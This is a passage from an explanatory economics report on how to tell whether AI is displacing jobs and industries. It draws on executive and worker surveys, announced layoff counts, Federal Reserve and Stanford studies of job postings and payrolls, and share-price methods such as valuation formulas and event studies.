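The researchers trust these forecasts partly because the executives have a good record of predicting their firms' total employment. But in a sample of about 40,000 such predictions, when expected growth was one percentage point higher, actual growth tended to be only about half a point higher. Individual executives therefore tend to expect bigger changes than their firms make, although their errors may cancel out in the average.

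Some forecasts look like guesses. British hotels and restaurants used AI less than any other sector (58% of firms) but expected it to cut their staff by 1.8%, while professional and scientific firms, which used it most (87%), expected a cut of about 1.2%. British firms that expected weaker employment growth in 2025 also forecast larger cuts from AI. AI may explain the weaker growth they expected, or executives may have been blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

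About 3,000 American workers who answered the same questions as the executives forecast that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. Executives know about hiring plans that their staff haven't heard of, which is a reason to give their view more weight. But the two groups also disagreed about the past three years, when employees thought AI had added 0.3% to employment and American executives thought it had removed 0.1%. The forecasts run to about the end of 2028, so it is too early to say who is right.

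The economists also asked some of the British firms that expected cuts how they would make them. About two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving.

### Why surveys about AI disagree

Surveys define AI use differently. The New York Fed doesn't count firms that use AI only to search for information. Yotzov and colleagues included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and found that 78% of American firms used AI in November 2025. The Census Bureau's survey found 18% a month later. Part of the gap comes from weighting, because the 78% figure gives large firms more influence.

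Changing a survey question can also create an apparent trend. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so its later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. The New York Fed's 2024 survey listed older tools such as robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed office tasks. That may partly explain why 10% of AI users reported layoffs that year and only 1% did the next.

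Surveys that count every firm equally can also miss large job losses. Suppose that 99 firms employ 50 people each and one employs 10,000. If the large firm cuts a tenth of its staff because of AI, only 1% of firms report AI layoffs, but almost 7% of all the jobs are lost. This concern is realistic because larger British firms expected deeper cuts.

Optimism about the technology is another problem, as it was in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey of finance executives. The New York Fed economists suggested in 2024 that some of the firms' expectations might be too optimistic.

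### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total. That brought the count to 142,393 for the first eleven months of the year and 214,218 since 2023, according to the Chinese news report *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026). Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, about 15,000 more than Challenger had by then.

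The monthly numbers are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, Lichtenberg reports, before a sixteenfold jump in November. That jump is too large to reflect a month's improvement in AI's ability to replace people. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and the cuts may take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

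Announced cuts are also a poor guide to current layoffs. They rose 71% in November, but new claims for unemployment benefits were 181,000 in the latest weekly figures, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). That one week of claims exceeded all the cuts employers had blamed on AI in eleven months. Announced hiring can mislead too. Challenger's tally of hiring plans was up 36% for the year, yet US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November.

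The count records the reasons employers give, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that it does not independently measure the cause of each cut. A company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are falling, while another may avoid mentioning AI so as not to upset its staff. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, has also raised the possibility that some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI, not because AI is doing the work. In the first eleven months of 2026, cuts blamed on AI were 160% higher than a year earlier, while announced cuts as a whole were 41% lower. This could mean that AI is displacing more people or that employers are citing it more readily.

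The count also leaves out jobs cut by not filling vacancies. A firm that shrank from 1,000 people to 950 without dismissing anyone would add nothing to it, yet British executives expect to make most of their cuts this way.

The count is more useful for showing which industries have begun to link job cuts to AI. Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that in November these included consumer goods and insurance as well as technology. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons that month, their highest monthly total on record. That justifies a closer look at insurers' hiring and sales, but it is not evidence that they are losing customers.

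### Using hiring plans

As with firms' own sales measures, it is best to track one question in one survey over time. In early 2025 the British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8%, and around the end of the year they expected a cut of 1.4%. If the question's wording changes, the series has to start again.

Plans should then be discounted according to that survey's own record. In the New York Fed surveys, the share of all service firms that reported layoffs was about a tenth of the share that had planned them in one comparison, and a little over four tenths in the other. If 6% of service firms planned AI layoffs in a future survey, a reasonable first guess is that 0.5% to 3% would later report them. Two comparisons are too few to make this range reliable, and it should not be applied to other surveys or to plans to hire fewer people.

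Dismissals and falls in hiring also need separate records. A fall in hiring is the earlier signal, but it has more possible causes. Dismissals are stronger evidence that an employer has made a firm decision, though not that AI is the reason. In an industry with three-year contracts, the six months that the New York Fed asks about would be far too short to judge whether either signal was a false alarm.

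## Job postings and payrolls: why studies of similar data disagree

Job postings, the published advertisements for vacancies, come a step after hiring plans, and analysts can count them by firm and occupation within days. In 2026, economists at three parts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, searched the same collection of postings for effects of AI. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington found no reduction in postings. The New York Fed found that postings had declined for the occupations most exposed to AI, but that the decline began before ChatGPT. The Dallas Fed found that AI was already reducing demand for work it can automate. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams compared.

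### What a posting measures

All three teams used data from Lightcast, a company that collects job adverts from more than 220,000 websites. The same job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of the adverts it finds as duplicates, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. It ignores repeats of an advert for 60 days and then counts the job again. A job advertised every day for a year would count as six postings, so hard-to-fill jobs have more weight in the data than jobs filled quickly.

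In a 2024 survey reported by Fortune (2026), 40% of employers said they had advertised at least one role in the previous year that they did not intend to fill. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) quotes an estimate from Revelio Labs, a jobs-data firm, that one in five postings led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. If that is right, 100 adverts led to 80 hires in 2018 but only 50 in 2024, so a steady number of postings would hide a fall in hiring of more than a third. Fake adverts do not account for all of the increase, since employers also abandon genuine searches.

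Employers fill many jobs without advertising them. Workplaces that report no vacancies at the end of a month make more than 40% of the next month's hires, according to research cited by Workshift, a news site about education and work. Construction firms often recruit by word of mouth, and Lightcast says its data may under-represent construction, food preparation and the arts. Hospitals and clinics, by contrast, advertise heavily. In another large collection of US adverts, healthcare practitioners and technicians made up 14% of expired postings but only 5% of job changes, according to the LMI Institute, a body for labour-market analysts.

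Employers also fill vacancies internally. If a manager leaves and the firm promotes a junior colleague, the only advert may be for the junior's old job, which is listed under a different occupation from the manager's. If the firm doesn't replace the junior, there is no advert at all.

These gaps matter mainly when they change over time or differ between the jobs an analyst is comparing. AI could widen one of them by making adverts easier to write and applications easier to sort, which may lead employers to advertise more jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

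### Three studies of the same postings

In a Federal Reserve Board paper, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) examined whether employers advertise fewer jobs after adopting AI. For 72 industries, they compared the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they were using AI with job postings one, three, six and twelve months later, using data from September 2023 to November 2025. An adoption rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 0.3% fewer postings after six months, with a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way. The estimates for the other intervals were positive, and none of the four was statistically distinguishable from zero.

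Liu and Webber repeated the test on about 1.05 million firms, measuring a firm's adoption by the share of its earlier adverts that listed AI or machine-learning skills. Adopters posted slightly more jobs a month later, but there was no difference after a year. Few adverts list such skills, so even if adoption had caused the whole difference, it would have raised postings in 2025 by 0.13% at most. Liu and Webber warn that total postings could have stayed steady while some occupations lost jobs, if firms had moved their hiring elsewhere.

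The New York and Dallas teams started from occupations instead of employers. Both used AI exposure scores from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Exposure scores measure the share of an occupation's work that AI can do or is observed doing. Anthropic's "observed exposure" score starts from a US government list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude and half weight to tasks where Claude assists them, then averages across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Computer programmers score 75% and data-entry keyers 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

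The score is based on what people do with AI, which is an advantage over a list of what AI could do. But it covers only one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming, so it may understate exposure in work where people prefer other products. The Dallas economists don't say which release of the data they used, so their scale may not match New York's exactly.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026) is an event study, which compares outcomes before and after an event with what would have been expected without it. The event here is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The study compares quarterly job postings from 2018 to 2025 in occupations scoring at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI exposure with postings in all other occupations. If AI had caused a decline, the two groups should have moved together until the release and then diverged.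 Instead, the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. Among exposed occupations, junior and senior postings moved roughly in parallel, although much of the worry about AI concerns junior workers.

*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, the Dallas analysis that Dodini and Smith published in September, compares more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas. For each ten points of extra exposure, postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by early 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole country. Dodini and Smith estimate that exposure to AI cut total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

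| | Federal Reserve Board | New York Fed | Dallas Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Use of AI by an industry or firm | Exposure of an occupation, above or below 0.2 | Exposure of an occupation, per ten points |
| Postings compared | Totals for industries and firms | Occupations across the economy | Occupations within each industry |
| Start of the data | September 2023 | 2018 | Before ChatGPT |
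| Result | No reduction | Gap opened before ChatGPT, steady after 2023 | 5% fewer by end of 2023, about 8% by early 2025 |

### How the answers can differ

When AI takes an employer's customers, studies that classify employers by whether they use AI can reach the opposite result from studies that classify kinds of work by their exposure to it. For example, a translation agency that doesn't use AI may stop hiring because its clients now translate documents with a chatbot. A study of adoption counts the agency as a non-adopter with falling postings, which makes adopters look better by comparison. A study of exposure counts the drop in its adverts for translators as an effect of AI. The Board's approach, like survey questions about a firm's own use of AI, is therefore poorly suited to detecting disruption.

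A total can also hide a change in the mix of jobs. Here is a made-up firm that advertises 100 jobs a year:

| Adverts in a year | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs, such as customer support | 40 | 28 | −30% |
| Other jobs, such as site engineers | 60 | 72 | +20% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A study of total postings finds no effect, while a study that compares exposed jobs with the others finds a large one and overstates the cut. If postings for exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, the firm would have advertised 48 instead of 28, a shortfall of 42%. But the firm cut only 12 of its original 40 postings for exposed jobs, or 30%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the jobs it added elsewhere.

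Dodini and Smith found this kind of shift in Texas, but it can't explain all of the disagreement, because existing firms with more exposed jobs also cut their total postings 8% to 9% by early 2026. The dates may explain some of the rest. In the Dallas figures, more than half of the fall had happened by the end of 2023. The Board's data start in September 2023, so its economists could only look for further falls from an already lower level.

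Comparisons of occupations across the whole economy also reflect how their industries are doing. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate in *Looking for the Ladder* that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. If technology firms stop hiring for any reason, a comparison across industries will show exposed jobs falling behind. The Dallas method avoids this by comparing a software firm's programmers with its other staff. But if AI took away half of an industry's customers and its firms cut every kind of job equally, a comparison within that industry would show no gap.

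The trend before ChatGPT's release matters most. Suppose that exposed occupations had been losing 1% of their postings a quarter, relative to other jobs, since early 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, and that this continued. By the fourth quarter of 2023, their relative postings would be about 5% lower than in the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole drop to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but the New York Fed economists also found that the decline started early. The Dallas estimate for 2023 is also hard to attribute entirely to AI because, late that year, fewer than one in ten large American businesses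 planned to use AI in the next six months.

The possible AI effect after 2023 is smaller under the New York result than under the Dallas result, and the within-industry comparison is the most likely reason. Running both comparisons on the same occupations and years would test this explanation.

### What payroll records add

Payroll records count people in jobs, including jobs that were never advertised. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls covering more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using ratings of what language models could do, and compare employment by age since November 2022.

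They found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). As with the made-up firm, growth in the comparison group accounts for almost half of this gap. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

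The headline figures in successive versions of the paper are not all comparable. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and in November Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16%, both from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it grew by four points, not the six between 13% and 19%.

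The employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and those in other occupations came from fewer hires. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the others. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly used AI to help with their work.

These results seem to conflict with the New York Fed's finding that junior and senior postings fell together, but Iscenko and Curto Millet offer a way to reconcile them. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds arrive. Each older group gains as many workers from the group below as it loses. A freeze that applies equally at every level can therefore look like a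 cut aimed at the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the firms in their sample cut young hires by more than this effect would require, and that the same gap appears in jobs that don't need a degree. The ageing effect would also occur if AI caused the freeze, so we can't infer much about the cause from it.

### Rival causes of the hiring slowdown

Rising interest rates are the most prominent rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, just as postings for exposed occupations peaked, and technology and finance firms are sensitive to borrowing costs. Iscenko and Curto Millet add that much of the decline came too early for AI to explain it. Among the software engineers and customer service workers the Stanford team highlighted, almost half of the fall in young workers' employment happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for large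 companies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are on average less exposed to interest rates. Construction jobs, for example, are more exposed to interest rates and less exposed to AI. They acknowledge weaknesses in their interest-rate measure, which is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods industries. It may therefore miss how higher rates affected software firms in 2022. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

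In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that, after they controlled for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explained at least part of the earlier fall.

Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A correction would account for the first 13 points of that fall, which were complete by November 2022, but not for the 17 that followed.

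A 2022 change in tax law also made programmers more expensive to employ, because American firms could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they left out computer occupations and was slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. These results are good evidence against the tax explanation and any other explanation that concerns only the technology industry.

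Education is harder to dismiss as a rival cause. The table shows the Stanford estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after controlling for each rival cause.

| Rival cause allowed for | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Interest rates | 17.8% |
| Remote work | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1% |
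| All three | 8.0% |

The last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But most exposed jobs require degrees, and AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without education as a range.

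The Stanford sample may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13% between the most and least exposed fifths, while a large Census Bureau household survey showed about 2%. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services (23% and 21%) but differed in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey.

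Government hiring records give some support to the Stanford results. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), found that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. However, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Hiring may still have slowed, since people who miss out on one job may take another or go back to college, but the finding limits how much harm a slowdown can have done.

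Something other than AI probably started the slowdown in 2022, and AI has probably added to it since about 2024, mainly for young people entering office jobs. How much AI has added is still uncertain. Adjusting for education halves the Stanford estimate, and the effect of adjusting for each firm's overall employment has changed with how the team processed the data.

### From an occupation to an industry

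Most of this evidence covers occupations rather than industries. Programmers work for banks, hospitals and retailers as well as software firms. A fall in adverts for programmers could mean that software firms are losing customers, or that employers everywhere need fewer programmers for the same work.

To judge an industry, an analyst has to count the postings of named incumbents and compare them with postings in other industries. Suppose insurers, which announced a record number of job cuts in November 2026, post 20% fewer adverts for customer service staff. If hotels and energy suppliers also post 20% fewer, the cause is common to customer service work. If the fall at insurers is much larger, the cause is specific to insurers. Lost business is the more likely explanation if insurers' adverts for jobs less exposed to AI are falling too, and automation is more likely if those adverts are steady.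 Growing postings at AI companies that sell insurance would strengthen the case for disruption, though start-ups often hire with investors' money before they have many customers.

A series of job postings should start by 2018 or 2019, because one that begins in 2021 starts in the middle of a hiring boom, and almost any later figure looks like a collapse. If insurers' adverts for jobs exposed to AI were already falling at the same rate before AI tools came into use, the later fall is not a signal of AI disruption.

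A second source can then show whether hiring changed or only advertising did. Companies' annual reports usually give staff numbers, and government statistics count hires by industry, though they come out later. If postings have dropped by a third but staff numbers are steady after a year, the firms may have started filling jobs from inside, or fewer people may be leaving. If staff numbers are falling while postings are steady, the adverts may not be leading to hires.

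The analyst should also keep a copy of the data, because Lightcast reclassifies its entire history of postings every month. The figures behind a January signal may have changed by the time anyone checks whether it was a false alarm.

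## Share prices: what a fall says and what it leaves out

A share price can respond to a new AI product within minutes, long before employers advertise fewer jobs, because it reflects the profits shareholders expect many years ahead. This makes it one of the earliest indicators of disruption, but it also moves for many reasons unrelated to new technology.

### Why a distant threat lowers the price now

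Investors value future cash at less than its face amount, because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait and because the cash may never arrive. The yearly rate at which they mark it down is the discount rate. At 9%, a payment of 5 due in a year is worth 4.59 today. If the firm's cash then grows by 4% a year, each further payment is worth about 95.4% as much today as the one before it (1.04 divided by 1.09). Adding up this endless, shrinking series gives a short formula:

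Value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If a firm generates cash of 5 next year and that cash grows 4% a year, the firm is worth 5 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = 100 at a 9% discount rate. Cash from after year five makes up 79% of that value, and cash from after year ten makes up 63%.

Suppose investors learn that a rival will take half of the firm's cash from year eleven on. They should value the later cash at 31 instead of 63, so the price drops from 100 to 69, although revenue will not change for a decade. If they think there is only a one-in-four chance of this, the price drops to 92. An analyst who allowed three years for the loss to appear would count either drop as a false alarm, even if the rival did take the cash from year eleven.

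The formula shows how much a share's price depends on beliefs about the distant future. It is a poor guide to what any share is worth, because no real firm grows at the same rate forever.

### Several explanations for the same fall

Suppose the firm's price falls 26%, from 100 to 74, but next year's cash will still be 5. At least three changes in investors' beliefs would each explain the whole fall.

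| What investors now believe | Calculation | Is this disruption? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash will grow by about 2.2% a year, not 4% | 5 ÷ (9% − 2.2%) ≈ 74 | Not by itself, since cash still grows |
| The right discount rate is about 10.8%, not 9% | 5 ÷ (10.8% − 4%) ≈ 74 | No |
| There is a 35% chance that cash will shrink by 10% a year | 65% of 100, plus 35% of 26 ≈ 74 | A 35% chance of it |

The 26 in the last row is the value of a firm whose cash flow shrinks by 10% a year, calculated as 5 ÷ (9% + 10%).

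You can't tell from the price alone which explanation is right, and the answer may be a mixture. If the discount rate rose by half a point, to 9.5%, a 26% chance of shrinking cash flows would explain a price of 74. An analyst who overlooked the rate change would conclude that investors saw a 35% chance of disruption.

Debt also affects how far shares fall, because the formula values the whole business and lenders have first claim on it. If a business is worth 100 and owes 40, its shares are worth 60. If the value of the business falls 16%, to 84, the shares fall about 27%, provided the debt keeps its value. Shares in two firms facing the same threat can therefore fall by very different amounts because one firm has borrowed more.

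### Other reasons why prices move

Interest rates affect the discount rate, and a change in them moves some share prices more than others. In the example, a half-point rise in the discount rate cuts the price by 9%. A firm expected to grow by 6% a year would lose 14%, because more of its value lies in the distant future. Software firms have tended to grow fast, so a rise in interest rates can make their shares fall further than the market, and the fall can be mistaken for the effect of a new technology.

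Investors also change their minds. In January 2025 Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and efficient models. By October Nvidia had briefly become the first company worth $5 trillion (CNN, 2026). Investors can be right about a technology but wrong about the timing, as when gas company shares slumped in 1878 on news of Edison's work on electric light.

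Some selling has little to do with the firm whose shares fall. Many funds hold shares in every large firm in a sector, and when investors withdraw money, the funds sell some of each holding in proportion. Shares in a firm that AI can't easily replace then fall along with shares in one that it can. If the falls within a sector are all about the same size, fund selling or interest rates are more likely causes than AI, which should hurt some firms much more than others.

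A price can also fail to move because investors expected the news. If they already see a 35% chance of shrinking cash, and a rival's new product is about as good as they feared, the price stays at 74. If the product is less capable than they feared, the price rises on the day the competition arrives. Analysts who look only at reactions to announcements would miss the threat in both cases.

A share index can also understate incumbents' losses because its members change. Suppose one of ten equally large firms in an index loses 80% of its value while the others stay flat. The index provider replaces it with an AI company as large as each of the others, which then doubles in value. The index ends up about 1% higher than it started, although the original ten firms lost 8% of their combined value. Tracking a fixed list of incumbents avoids this.

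New competitors may not be listed on the stock market. If customers move from listed firms to a private start-up, the listed firms' shares fall, but no share price reflects the start-up's gain. That makes it hard to tell whether the listed firms lost business to a rival or demand weakened.

### Partial remedies

#### Comparing with the market

The first step is to remove the market's movement from the fall. A share that falls 26% while the market falls 20% has lost only 7.5% relative to it (0.74 ÷ 0.80 = 0.925). But if a few AI suppliers are driving the whole market up, bakeries and railways will lag behind it too, even if AI isn't disrupting them. A better comparison for software firms would be other fast-growing firms with little exposure to AI, since their shares should react to interest rates in a similar way.

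#### Comparing forecasts with the earnings multiple

The earnings multiple is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. If the firm in the example earns 5 a share, its multiple is 20 at a price of 100 and 14.8 at a price of 74. Any price change comes from a change in expected earnings, a change in the multiple, or both. If analysts cut their forecast from 5 to 4.5 as the price falls to 74, expected earnings have dropped by 10% and the multiple by 18%, to 16.4.

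Analysts mostly forecast the next few years, so a threat ten years away lowers the multiple and leaves the forecasts unchanged. A higher discount rate has the same effect, so later forecasts and earnings are more informative than the fall itself. If analysts cut their forecasts over the following year or two because customers are leaving, the fall in the multiple was an early warning. If earnings come in as forecast and the multiple recovers, it was probably a false alarm. If earnings hold up and the multiple stays low, it is still unclear whether the threat is real.

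#### Event studies of share prices

An event study can isolate the reaction to one piece of news. The analyst first uses several months of earlier returns to estimate how a share usually moves with the market. This gives two numbers: beta, which is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha, its average daily return when the market is flat. Then, for each day around the event:

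Abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The sum over the days is the cumulative abnormal return. Here is a made-up example for a software share with an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2:

| Day | Market | Share | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI product released | −1.0% | −6.0% | −1.2% | −4.8% |
| Next day | −0.5% | −3.0% | −0.6% | −2.4% |
| Day after that | +0.5% | +1.0% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
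| Total | −1.0% | −8.0% | −1.2% | −6.8% |

Whether −6.8% is unusual depends on how much the share's abnormal return normally varies. If it typically varies by 2% a day, it varies by about 3.5% over three days, and a fall this large would happen by chance in about one three-day period in forty.

Averaging over many firms reduces the noise, but by less than it would if their share prices moved independently, because firms in one industry share most of their news. Suppose twenty software firms fell 6.8% on average. If their movements were independent, that fall would be almost nine times the normal variation in the average. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, it would be about 3.4 times.

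Share-price reactions are harder to interpret when the sample is small. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measured the reactions of eight firms that service older computer systems and sixteen financial firms that depend on such systems around several AI-related events in early 2026. Around the 24 February event, the service firms' average return was close to zero and the financial firms did worse, though the service firms might have seemed more likely to be hurt. Unrelated bad news at two or three of the firms could have changed that result.

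An event study also measures only the surprise. It shows what investors learned in a few days, and they may be wrong.

### What researchers have read from share prices

#### The release of ChatGPT

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how investors reacted when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help with, then worked out how exposed each listed American firm's workforce was from the jobs its employees did. Over the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed fifth of firms returned about 5% more than shares in the least exposed fifth.

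The gap did not reverse afterwards. In the 2024 version of the paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues also found the gap among firms in the same industry, and it remained when they left out the technology sector. Employers cut postings for exposed occupations, while the profits of firms with exposed workforces rose. Investors seem to have expected those firms to do the same work with fewer people and keep the savings.

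Analysts' forecasts fit this reading. Dessaint (2025) notes in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed firms but not their sales forecasts, as one would expect if AI cuts costs without bringing in customers.

The study is a limited guide to disruption because it compares listed firms with each other and can't show whether they gained or lost as a group against newcomers. Another limit is that competition may later force the firms to pass the savings on to customers. Eisfeldt and colleagues think firms with large stores of their own data are better protected from this, and share gains were larger at those firms.

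#### Share returns and measured AI use

A more recent approach relies on records of AI use rather than judgements about tasks or jobs. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models. The data cover January 2024 to April 2026 and about 2% of the world's current AI use. They combined the weekly growth in text processed, money spent and active users into an index of AI use. For each American share, they then estimated how its weekly return moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

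Each week, the shares were sorted into fifths by this estimate of how closely they moved with AI use. Over 108 weeks, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by an average of 0.60% in the week after sorting. This compounds to about 37% a year before trading costs, which is so large that it probably reflects an unusual period.

Borri and colleagues checked several rival explanations:

| Version of the test | Average weekly gap |
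|---|---|
| Main result | 0.60% |
| All firms count equally, whatever their size | 0.29% |
| Allowing for returns on semiconductor shares | 0.35% |
| Allowing for returns on technology shares | 0.49% |
| Allowing for public interest in AI, from Google searches | 0.69% |
| Leaving out weeks when a leading AI company released a major model | 0.34% |

The gap shrinks in most of these tests but doesn't disappear. It was much smaller in other developed countries (0.10%) and statistically indistinguishable from zero in emerging markets. In an event study of 29 major model releases, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 1.7% over about a week, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The top fifth had started to pull ahead before the releases, so investors may have anticipated some of the news.

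The economists offer two interpretations. Investors may demand a higher return for holding shares that depend on an uncertain technology, or AI may have improved faster than they expected. The result for weeks without a major release is some evidence against the second interpretation, but good news about AI also arrives between releases. The sample covers just over two years of rapid progress, so it can't show which interpretation is right. OpenRouter's users are also disproportionately software developers.

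The measure has a more basic weakness for judging a single industry, because 13 weekly returns are very few for estimating how one share responds to anything. Among large American companies, the estimate was most negative for the vaccine maker Moderna, and it was also strongly negative for the cosmetics company Estée Lauder and for AMD, which makes AI chips. These companies are not obvious victims of AI, and the estimate for technology firms as a group was close to zero. When the economists averaged the estimates by occupation, they were almost unrelated to the usual scores of how much of the work AI can do, with correlations below 0.08. Investors may know things that the scores miss, but Moderna's shares may also have fallen in weeks of fast AI growth for unrelated reasons.

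#### From share prices to hiring

The same method can test whether share prices move before hiring does. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a narrower index, the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. The paper matches 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million of their job postings. Firms whose shares rose more when agent use grew had slower growth in postings afterwards. A difference of one standard deviation in this share price response, which is a typical gap between firms, went with 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The difference was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs. General exposure to AI did not predict postings once the analysis accounted for exposure to agents.

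The firms that later cut their job postings were those whose shares did relatively well when agent use grew, so their shareholders probably expected lower costs. A fall in hiring that follows a rise in the share price is therefore weak evidence of disruption, and may be evidence against it.

Investors react differently when AI threatens what a firm sells. Fortune (2026) reported that software shares fell around the world in early 2026 after Anthropic released plug-ins for office work, which it had billed as a minor update. Green, Li and Papanikolaou, cited by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, found that firms with products that are easier to deliver digitally did worse around that launch. An analyst should therefore score an industry separately on how much of its work AI can do and how much of its product AI can replace. A law firm might score high on both, whereas a bank's call centre staff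 may be highly exposed while its deposits are not.

### Why new-technology shares can soar and then crash

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that technology shares can boom and crash even when all investors are rational.

In their model, a new technology arrives and nobody knows how productive it will be. A few small firms try it, and everyone else watches the results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

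Uncertainty about growth raises the small firms' value at first. Under the formula, a firm with cash of 5 that is equally likely to grow by 2% or 6% a year is worth either 71 or 167, an average of 119. With certain growth of 4%, it would be worth 100. The possible gains are larger than the possible losses, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other things.

Uncertainty makes prices rise and then fall only if two other things happen. First, good results from the small firms raise expected profits and push their shares up. Second, those results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then the remaining uncertainty affects everybody's income. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they demand a higher return. If the discount rate in the example rises from 9% to 10.5%, the uncertain firm's value drops from 119 to 85. Eventually the higher discount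 rate outweighs the good news and the shares fall, even though the technology has succeeded.

The pattern appeared around the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq index, which Pástor and Veronesi used to represent firms with the new technology, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and had fallen back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta against the older exchanges doubled between 1997 and 2002, as the model predicts. Productivity growth then picked up. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar pattern in American railway shares before 1861.

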